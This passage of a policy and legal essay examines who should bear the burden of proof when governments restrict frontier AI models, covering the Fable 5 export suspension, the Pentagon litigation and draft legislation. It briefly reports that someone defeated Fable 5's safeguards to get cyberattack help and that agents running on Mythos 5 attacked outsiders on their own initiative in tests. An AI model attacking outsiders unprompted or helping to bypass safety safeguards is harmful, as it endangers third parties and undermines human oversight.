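The government never published a full account of its reasons, but Freifeld and Shepardson, who saw the letter, report that Lutnick feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. This is compatible with Anthropic's complaint, because a company can know that the government fears foreign spies without knowing what is wrong with its product or how to fix it.

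David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the dispute in much graver terms, as summarized in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had defeated Fable 5's safeguards in a way that enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. If so, Anthropic did have notice and a chance to act, although only informally.

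Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and not from a phone call by Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that assessments were handled elsewhere in the department, by CAISI. But Transformer had reported that CAISI played only a peripheral role in the decision. Kessler also said that such a letter does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review license applications. So a request for an exception to the order would have gone through more checks than the order itself.

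The legal basis was also uncertain. Such letters let the Commerce Department impose a license requirement on one company immediately and privately, and it has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a separate case, thought export law plausibly reached the model's weights and perhaps some dangerous output. He doubted it reached a foreign customer who only uses a model running on American servers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to that kind of remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

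Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the APA, including its burden-of-proof rule and the usual provisions for judicial review. Anthropic could have brought constitutional claims, but it could not have used *Greenwich Collieries* to make the Commerce Department prove its case.

### How the suspension ended

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, in a letter that cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business'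 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the June 12 letter.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell officials about malicious activity, to search for security weaknesses and repair them, and to contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic listed more commitments, including early government access to its most capable models, staff to work with government testers and computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupted ordinary programmers more often.

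Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's final assessment of the danger. The report that prompted the letter came from Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested whether eight other models, including some of its own older and smaller ones, could also demonstrate the exploit, and all eight could. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If so, the original safeguards were much less flawed than Sacks suggested. But this is Anthropic's own account of what the government's experts thought. Lutnick's phrase "now presented" could mean either that the danger had passed or that it was never there.

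As in the earlier comparison, the charge concerned the model's capabilities and inadequate safeguards. Anthropic responded with an argument about marginal risk, comparing Fable 5 with other models already on sale. Officials could have replied that the right comparison was with the tools attackers had before any such model existed. No law specified the baseline, and neither side had to defend its choice before a judge.

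### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic was already fighting the government over a different order. It had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic. Days later the Pentagon formally labeled the company a "supply chain risk" under two procurement laws. Congress had assigned challenges under one of those laws to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

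Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California on March 26, when Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures while the case continued. She found in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that the company had received no notice or chance to respond, which probably violated its right to due process. She also rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that an American company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government.

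Judge Lin's final ruling on August 27, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), shows how notice can prevent a mistake. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might shut Claude down or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic's executives explained under oath that the company could not reach a model once the military had deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. Lin applied the *Mathews* test and concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. The government had not shown that an emergency prevented it from asking, or that secrecy did, since it later filed the entire record in public.

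The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in wartime. On September 25 it upheld the label, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the government did not have to show bad intent. Anthropic said it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior in each new version and that the military could not use old versions forever.

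The majority also found that notice after the fact was enough. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had declined to reconsider on June 3. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic had failed to change his mind, it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. This reasoning is weak as a general rule, because an official who has publicly condemned a company is harder to persuade than one who has not yet decided.

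Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it up because that court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

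Neither court had to decide who should bear the burden of proof when a model's danger to the public is in doubt. The Pentagon was choosing what to buy, and Lin stressed that it could pick any supplier it liked. But the two rulings show how much depends on a judge's willingness to question the government. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which criticizes the result, notes that the D.C. Circuit invoked the need for "more deference" on national security. (CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.) A regulator's burden of proof is fairly light if the judge defers to it, which is why the supplement law's ban on deference to the FDA matters.

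### Fair procedure under either burden

Notice, reasons, prompt review and an impartial judge are all possible whichever side has to convince the decision-maker.

| Safeguard | If the regulator must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency names the danger it alleges and hands over the test results behind it | The agency publishes in advance what a developer must show, and names any gap in the evidence |
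| Reasons | A written decision explains why the evidence proves danger | A written decision explains why the evidence leaves too much doubt |
| Prompt review | A court must confirm or lift the order by a fixed date | The agency must rule on the application by a fixed date, and the developer can then appeal |
| Impartial judge | Someone outside the agency weighs the evidence | Someone outside the agency weighs the evidence |

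Drug companies already have most of the protections in the right-hand column. The FDA must give a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it formally refuses to approve a new drug, and the company can appeal the refusal to a federal court.

Pesticide makers carry the burden of proof even when the government tries to remove a product that is already on sale. In 1975 the EPA sought to suspend most uses of two insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane, because it believed they caused cancer. Their manufacturer, Velsicol, received notice and a full hearing before an administrative law judge, who recommended against suspension because the evidence of cancer in laboratory animals did not convince him. The head of the EPA overruled him. In 1976 a federal appeals court largely upheld the suspension and agreed that Velsicol carried the burden. Critics could fairly object that a political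 appointee overruled the judge, but that objection would be just as serious if the agency had carried the burden.

The burden of proof matters more to a developer when the official is hostile. In the earlier example, a test of 100 tasks with a legal limit of 50 percent leaves every score from 42 to 58 inconclusive. An official with a grudge can lawfully block a model that scores 45 if the developer must prove safety, and a judge will uphold the decision, but the official cannot block that model if the regulator must prove danger. This is the best reason to connect due process with the burden of proof. Fixed criteria and deadlines only partly prevent this abuse, because somebody still has to judge whether the developer tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

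But an official can also protect a favored company by abusing a rule that puts the burden of proof on the regulator. If nobody brings a case, that company's model stays on the market with a score of 70. The people at risk usually cannot force the agency to bring one, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts normally will not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Due process does not give them a hearing either, though it gives one to the company that could lose its product.

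### What a hearing in June could have settled

The June case is good evidence that existing law lets an official exercise arbitrary power over a model. One cabinet secretary shut down a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people, without publishing his reasons or following any stated standard. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but still called the letter "standardless". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and given its quarrel with Anthropic, that is hard to dismiss as an oversight. Officials still have this power, and Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay out of the voluntary testing program.

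It is much weaker evidence for making regulators prove danger. A statute that required an AI regulator to do so would not have stopped Lutnick, because he used export law, which would still have been available to him. Anthropic did not ask for such a rule either. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

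A strict burden of proof could even make officials more likely to improvise orders. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through private letters to single companies. If the AI statute requires a long trial first, an official who sincerely fears an attack next week will look for another power. Critics such as Cato would answer that Congress should narrow the other powers too. That is sensible, but Congress would then have to leave the government some lawful way to act quickly.

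A short hearing would have settled part of the factual dispute, whichever side had the burden of proof. The Amazon report existed, and Anthropic could run the same tasks on other models in days. The two sides would have argued about one document and one set of test results, in front of someone with no stake in the outcome.

The hearing could not have settled how likely someone was to find a far worse way around the safeguards. Testers had attacked Fable 5's protections for thousands of hours before release without finding a technique that unlocked hacking help in general, but Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually, for its model or any other. So the company could not have proved that its safeguards would hold, nor could the government have proved that they would fail while the model was on sale. One side still has to lose that argument, and the unfairness of the letter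 does not show which side it should be.

A hearing limited to the letter's concerns would not have covered every danger either, because the letter was about foreign users. Six weeks later, in AISI's tests, agents running on Mythos 5 began attacking outsiders on their own initiative.

### A lost sale and an irreversible release

People who want developers to bear the burden of proof often compare the two possible mistakes. If the state wrongly holds back a harmless model, the company loses some sales but can release the model later, whereas wrongly allowing a dangerous one may cause permanent harm.

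The comparison depends on how the developer releases the model. Suppose that keeping a model off the market costs its developer and customers $50 million a day, that an official sees a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, and that a suspension would prevent all the harm. If the model runs only on the developer's servers and any harm would occur at a steady rate, suspending it during the hearing is worthwhile when a dangerous model would do more than $500 million of harm a day. The length of the hearing doesn't affect this threshold, because the cost of the suspension and the harm it prevents both grow in proportion to that length.

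If the developer is about to publish the weights, stopping it even a day later is too late, so the official has to consider all the harm the model could ever do. A 20-day hearing delays the release at a cost of $1 billion, which is worthwhile if the total harm would exceed $10 billion. With a five-day hearing, that threshold falls to $2.5 billion. A quick hearing before an open release therefore costs the developer less and makes the delay easier for the official to justify. The same applies to a closed model if a single user could start an epidemic with it before the hearing ends.

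The reply is that a suspension can also do irreversible damage. Customers who lose a model overnight may move to a competitor and stay there. A leading model may have only months before a better one replaces it. If it leads for six months, 19 days offline is about a tenth of its useful life. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. The government pointed out that the company had kept growing that spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked the measures by then.

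Suspensions can also harm people outside the company. Organizations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws lost access to it, while attackers kept all their other tools. Rozenshtein warned that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A private company that wins a temporary court order usually has to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. Federal court rules exempt the United States government from this requirement, so the developer generally bears the cost of the government's mistake.

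Financial pressure also affects whether anyone tests the government's case. Anthropic had lost its two best models and had confidentially filed to go public, so it had good reasons to accept the government's conditions in June instead of spending months in court to prove that it had been right. In *Freedman*, the Supreme Court made the censor go to court partly because it expected theater owners to give up before they sued.

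These losses are a strong reason to decide quickly, but a weaker reason to let a doubtful model stay on sale in the meantime. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), after New York suspended a harness-racing trainer whose horse had tested positive for a stimulant. State rules presumed that the trainer was at fault unless he showed otherwise. The Court held that the drug test and this presumption were enough to suspend him before a hearing. But it ruled that New York had violated his right to due process because the law didn't guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards, and he might have served the whole 15-day suspension before a slow one ended.

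## Writing the rule: who proves what, and when the burden moves

A legislature that wants regulators to prove danger must specify in statute who may ask for an order, what they have to show, who judges the evidence, and whether the model stays on sale in the meantime. The fullest text of this kind for frontier models is a confidential draft bill that the developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026.

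### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft turned a framework that Anthropic had published in June into legislative language. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework asked Congress to require independent safety testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describe how the draft would do this:

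1. An independent evaluator registers with the Commerce Department and checks the developer's models. The developer may pay the evaluator, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk must report it to the Department within 72 hours.
3. If the Department wants to stop the model, it must petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator has reported.
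4. The court decides every question "without deference" to the Department or the evaluator. It must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
5. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

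No other agency or official could suspend a model. Since the Department would be asking for an order, it would carry the burden of proof.

The words "without deference" would make the Department's task much harder. When a company challenges an agency's decision, the judge usually asks whether the agency had enough evidence and reasoned sensibly, so the agency can win even if the judge would have weighed the facts differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what statutes mean, but it left most deference to their factual findings in place. Under the draft, a judge with no background in machine learning would decide the facts anew.

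The procedure would stop a dangerous model only if the evaluator noticed the danger, the Department decided to sue and the judge agreed. If each step had a 70 percent chance of going right once the earlier ones had, the procedure would catch about 34 percent of dangerous models. It would also block few harmless ones. If each participant had a 20 percent chance of mistaking a harmless model for a dangerous one, fewer than 1 percent of harmless models would be blocked. How well this procedure works overall depends on how many models are dangerous and how much harm each would do.

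### The objections and Anthropic's defense

Charlie Bullock objected that the draft set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. He expects evaluators to compete to be lenient, as he predicts they will in Illinois. A lenient evaluator would do more damage under this draft. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that an evaluator picked by the laboratory would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. If that evaluator reported nothing, the Department might not know that it had a case to bring.

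Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft told the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but did not mention the harm of failing to block it. In an ordinary preliminary injunction case, under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a judge weighs the hardship on both sides and the public interest. A judge could still weigh these under the draft, since the Department must show a threatened catastrophe before the judge reaches that step. But the developer's lawyers would argue that Congress chose its list of harms deliberately.

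Calvin also thought the draft could make it harder to get an order than it is today. It would override state laws on frontier AI, and its wording would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. State courts that can now hear such cases would lose that power, leaving only the federal petition.

Mowshowitz objected most to the timing. He thinks mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue its case afterwards in a quick court challenge. In his view, the government already has this power in practice, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, but uses it in a "terrible ad hoc fashion".

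Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. He said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the standard could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He wanted judges to be able to act fast in emergencies, as they already can with urgent dangers from workplaces and chemicals. He said the thresholds came directly from California law and might need another look. He also said Anthropic would revise the language overriding state law, which he called "not precise enough".

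His point about thresholds is accurate, but the two texts use the same numbers for different purposes. California uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and write about, while the draft used them to define the risks that would allow a court to intervene. A legislature could sensibly set the threshold for reporting lower or higher than the threshold for a ban, so there is no reason to expect the two to be equal. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and, as far as anyone has reported, caused far less than $1 billion in damage. To stop the models involved, the Department would have had to argue that they were about to do something far worse.

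Cimino added that the petition would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on any other agency or official suspending a model. If export controls survived, the draft would not have protected Anthropic from a letter like the one it received in June, and an official with a weak case could avoid the judge by sending another letter. Otherwise, the government would have to replace its fastest tool with a slower one.

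### Emergency orders in other industries

Cimino did not name the laws he had in mind. The closest matches are section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976.

Section 13 covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure workers immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement procedures could remove the danger. An inspector who finds one cannot close the workplace, but must tell the employer and the workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to federal court. The judge can issue an order without hearing from the employer first, but that order lasts at most five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses, workers who might be hurt can sue to make the Secretary go to court. Anthropic's critics could fairly ask for an equivalent right, because under the draft nobody could do anything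 if the Commerce Department chose not to petition.

Section 7 lets the EPA ask a court to seize an imminently hazardous chemical or to make its manufacturer warn buyers and recall it. The risk is imminent if the chemical is likely to cause injury before the agency could finish an ordinary rule against it.

Both laws therefore define an imminent danger as one that the normal procedure would be too slow to prevent. A court order covers the period until inspectors issue citations or the agency writes a rule. Anthropic's draft had no slower procedure for stopping a model, so a court could not define "imminent" that way, and the draft would not cover a danger that was serious but not imminent. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that would help a novice grow a pathogen over a year. A judge might rule that an epidemic a year away is not imminent, even though an order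 issued after publication would be too late. A better definition would treat a risk as imminent if waiting would make it impossible to prevent.

Congress let the government act on dangerous mines before going to any court. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order people out of the affected area at once, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. Inspectors can use this power well partly because they know the mines, since the law requires them to inspect every underground mine at least four times a year.

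Courts can still overturn the decisions of an agency that acts first. OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, can also issue an emergency standard for whole industries, without the usual public comment, when workers face "grave danger". In a 2021 ruling against OSHA's vaccination rule for large employers, a federal appeals court counted ten emergency standards in the agency's fifty years. Opponents had challenged six in court, and only one of those had survived.

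The case of the weedkiller DCPA is closer to that of an AI developer that withholds evidence. If a pesticide company fails to provide required data, the EPA can suspend its product, and a hearing on the suspension is limited mainly to whether the company provided the data. In April 2022 the agency announced that it intended to suspend DCPA because the manufacturer, AMVAC, had still not submitted all the required studies after almost ten years. That August, AMVAC submitted a missing study on the thyroid. The EPA concluded from it that DCPA could harm unborn babies whose mothers were exposed. In August 2024 it halted all use of the product before any hearing, under an emergency power it had not used in almost 40 years.

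The EPA had been requesting a study for years, and the threat of losing sales produced it in four months. The agency did not have to prove any danger to make that threat. But it then took two more years to act on the study, so getting the evidence did not guarantee quick protection.

### The bills in Congress

The main frontier AI bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan support. Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, drawing it from the broader Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). LawAI describes that earlier text, a discussion draft, as the product of months of negotiation between Obernolte and Trahan. The new bill's duties, as listed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026),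 are burdens of production: model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier requirements for larger developers.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override state laws on frontier AI, but the Act would set standards for evaluators, while the draft would let them certify themselves. Hashim thinks the Act is the stronger bill overall, but prefers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

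Senators have discussed reversing the order of events in Anthropic's draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill under which the government could block certain models it judged unsafe and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also be legally required to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the tests and how much power the government should have.

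If the government can block a model before proving it is dangerous, the model stays off the market during the legal dispute. The company may also have to convince the judge, because a company that challenges an agency's decision normally has to show that the agency made a mistake. A statute could separate these two effects by letting the agency stop a model immediately but requiring the agency to prove the danger at a prompt hearing, just as the state may hold a suspect before trial but must still prove the crime.

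None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes a professor of public policy who expects them to be much more active on AI and a professor of public affairs who expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass.

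### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic's proposals for California differed from its federal draft. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated October 15, the day before Politico published the federal draft, the company said independent evaluators should report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if there was a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reports that a court order could cover a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying evaluators directly, which deals with part of Bullock's objection. But the federal draft, as written, would have prevented California from adopting the court procedure Anthropic was recommending.

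OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on October 20. It supported evaluators working inside companies and a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, but it did not support court orders to block risky models. Anthropic agreed that developers need a way to shut models down, but it warned that a law limited to shutdowns could give false comfort and preferred to include smaller steps, such as switching off one AI agent or cutting off one customer. Smaller steps also make the burden of proof easier to meet, because a judge may reasonably want less evidence before cutting off one customer than before withdrawing a model from everyone.

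On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that went further than the draft. According to Stanton, Amodei wants government agencies or evaluators they license to test every frontier model. Subject to a "well-defined administrative process", the government could block commercial releases, internal use and even training if the risk to the public was unacceptable, which is a broader test than imminent risk.

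A week later Amodei responded to criticism of the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that congressional offices had asked for the text and that he had not read it. His post, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), also gives a general argument for requiring the government to justify itself to a court. He argued that an agency that must explain its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous than one that can block anything it likes, because the latter never has to develop a careful procedure and may end up approving models too easily. A rule that sounds more lenient may therefore be stricter in practice.

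The government's treatment of Fable 5 is some evidence for his first claim, since officials tested and approved the model, then forced it offline within days. The history of chemicals regulation is evidence against his second. After the EPA lost the asbestos case in 1991, it prepared more carefully, but it also largely stopped trying to restrict chemicals already on the market. An agency that sues only when it is sure to win will look rigorous even if it ignores many dangerous products.

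### When silence is evidence

All of these proposals depend on what developers reveal. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a decision-maker can sometimes learn everything from a self-interested party by assuming the worst about whatever that party leaves out. This works only if the party knows the facts and can withhold them but cannot lie about them.

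Suppose ten developers have models with danger scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and each knows its own score. If the regulator assumes that a silent developer has an average score, 55, every developer with a lower score gains by publishing. The remaining five scores average 80, so the developers with 60 and 70 publish too. The last three average 90, so the developer with 80 publishes, and then the one with 90. Only the developer with the most dangerous model stays silent, so the regulator can infer its score.

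A strict regulator-proves rule prevents this process because the court may not hold silence against the developer. A company whose model scores 100 can say nothing and win, because the state has no evidence. Under a developer-proves rule, a developer that stays silent always loses. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between parties with opposing interests can make up for a decision-maker who is not skeptical enough. In a dispute over an unreleased model, though, the regulator usually has no independent access to the facts.

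If some companies do not know their own scores, a company's silence does not prove that its score is bad, and companies with bad scores can hide among those that don't know. Ronald Dye identified this limit in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985).

To see how much hiding this allows, suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a share *u* of developers do not know theirs. Developers who know their scores then publish those below 100/(1 + √*u*) and hide those above it. If a quarter of developers do not know their scores, the cutoff is about 67. Half of the silent developers do not know their scores, which average 50, and the other half are hiding scores that average 83, so the regulator's best estimate for the silent group is about 67. If the law lets the state stop only models whose estimated score is above 70, it cannot stop any silent developer's model, even one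 that scores 100.

If only 4 percent of developers do not know their scores, the cutoff rises to about 83. Silence is then enough to stop a model, but the few honest developers who do not know their scores are stopped too. Skepticism works better and treats fewer developers unfairly when ignorance is rare. A legislature can make it rarer by requiring serious tests before release, so a duty to test should come before any rule that penalizes silence. Some ignorance will remain; even with considerable access, METR could not put an upper limit on some models' abilities.

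The theory also assumes that disclosure does not harm the developer, but test results may contain trade secrets. Letting evaluators examine the results on the developer's premises reduces the potential harm and makes a refusal to disclose them more suspicious.

### Making a refusal count

A legislature can leave the burden of proof on the regulator but require the developer to produce evidence. If the developer refuses, the law can allow an adverse inference, which means the judge may assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the developer's case. American judges already have a strong version of this power in civil suits, where they can treat a disputed fact as proved if a party disobeys an order to hand over evidence.

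The Commerce Department, which would bring the petitions under Anthropic's draft, regularly uses adverse inferences in trade cases. When it investigates whether a foreign company is selling goods in the United States at unfairly low prices, it sends the company detailed questions. If the company does not cooperate "to the best of its ability", the Department may choose from the available facts those that hurt the company, which usually means higher duties. In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the Department did not have to show that a company meant to obstruct. The court required companies to make their best effort and did not excuse careless record-keeping, though it did not demand perfection.

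This standard deals with much of Dye's problem because it separates developers that have done their best from those that never tried. If a developer tested seriously, kept its records and still does not know how dangerous its model is, the judge should infer nothing from that ignorance.

A refusal is stronger evidence of danger when developers of harmless models rarely refuse. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that the developer of a dangerous model would refuse access 80 percent of the time. If developers of harmless models would refuse 30 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of danger to 53 percent. If they would refuse only 10 percent of the time, it raises the chance to 77 percent. Protecting trade secrets and model weights gives developers of harmless models less reason to refuse, which makes the inference stronger as well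 as fairer.

A regulator could abuse the inference by demanding something unreasonable, such as a copy of the weights on a government server, and then winning because the developer refused. The statute should therefore let a judge approve or narrow the request before the developer has to comply. It should also let the court infer only that the model would have failed the test the developer blocked, not that it is dangerous in every way.

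### Pauses that expire

A short suspension that ends automatically gives the government time to collect evidence without giving it the power to keep a model off the market by doing nothing. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side, but it generally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

The expiry date must bind the regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission may suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days without a hearing. In the 1970s it used a series of these orders to keep one company's shares off the market for more than a year. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. An AI statute would need the same limit, with an exception for new evidence.

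At the earlier figure of $50 million a day, a ten-day pause would cost a developer and its customers $500 million, so a legislature would still want some evidence before allowing one. Ten days is enough to run hundreds of automated hacking tasks if the regulator has prepared them in advance, but far too short for a laboratory trial with novices. The expiry also protects the public poorly when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody could reverse the release that followed.

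### Requiring less certainty when the harm is greater

Some people would lower the standard of proof as the possible harm grows. The legal scholar John Kaplan explained the logic in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), using criminal and civil trials. A decision-maker who wants to minimize the expected harm from mistakes should require more certainty when mistakenly acting would be worse, and less when mistakenly failing to act would be worse.

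If wrongly releasing a model would do *R* times as much harm as wrongly stopping it, the official should stop the model whenever the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + *R*). This threshold is 50 percent, the ordinary civil standard, when the two mistakes are equally bad. It falls to 25 percent when a wrongful release is three times as bad, and to 5 percent when it is 19 times as bad. A short pause does less harm than a ban, so the formula also supports pausing a model on weaker evidence than a ban would require.

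A statute could easily count severity twice. Suppose it defines a dangerous model as one with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an epidemic. That low figure already reflects how severe an epidemic would be. If the statute also let the state act on only a 10 percent chance that a model met the definition, the state could act on an overall risk of about one in ten thousand. A legislature might want that, but it should choose the figure deliberately.

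Those who want the state to prove danger can reasonably object that nobody can measure *R* for an event that has never happened, so the side with the more frightening scenario could argue the standard down to almost nothing. The statute could prevent this by fixing the standards itself. It might require reasonable grounds, based on a test or an incident, for a ten-day pause, and proof that danger is more likely than not for anything longer. The European pesticide rule, which lets officials accept less certainty when a residue might be immediately harmful, also ties that exception to a measured quantity rather than a description of a disaster.

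### The European presumption

A presumption is a rule that lets one side prove an easy fact and makes the other side disprove a harder one. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations works this way. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties for the most advanced models apply, though the provider can later ask for a new assessment if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, but it must then make the case itself, using criteria listed in the Act.

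This presumption has low stakes because it determines only who must assess risks and report incidents, and the model stays on the market while the provider and the Commission disagree. If the presumption is wrong, the provider does unnecessary paperwork and testing. A crude measure of training is acceptable for that purpose, but it would be a poor reason to ban a model.

A legislature could base a presumption of danger on better evidence. For example, if a model with its refusals removed completed 59 of 100 tasks on a government test, the law could presume that it gives novices substantial help and leave the developer to show otherwise. The state would then not have to prove the hardest part of its case, the link between a computer test and what people can do in a laboratory. But the developer would need a real chance to rebut the presumption, because in Active Site's trial, novices who had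 models that did very well on computer tests completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

American lawmakers who copy the European design would have to specify what the presumption does. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case normally makes the other side produce some evidence but does not move the burden of proof. A developer could offer one expert's contrary opinion, and the state would again have to convince the judge. If Congress wants the developer to have to convince the judge instead, the statute has to make that clear.

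### A borderline model and a refusal

Suppose a developer's own test scores a closed model at 55 out of 100, and the legal limit is 50. With the 5 percent error rate used earlier, that score falls in the borderline zone between 42 and 58, where neither side can prove its case. The regulator asks to test a version without refusals, and the developer says no. The table shows what happens under three rules. The middle rule combines a duty to give access, a ten-day pause and an adverse inference.

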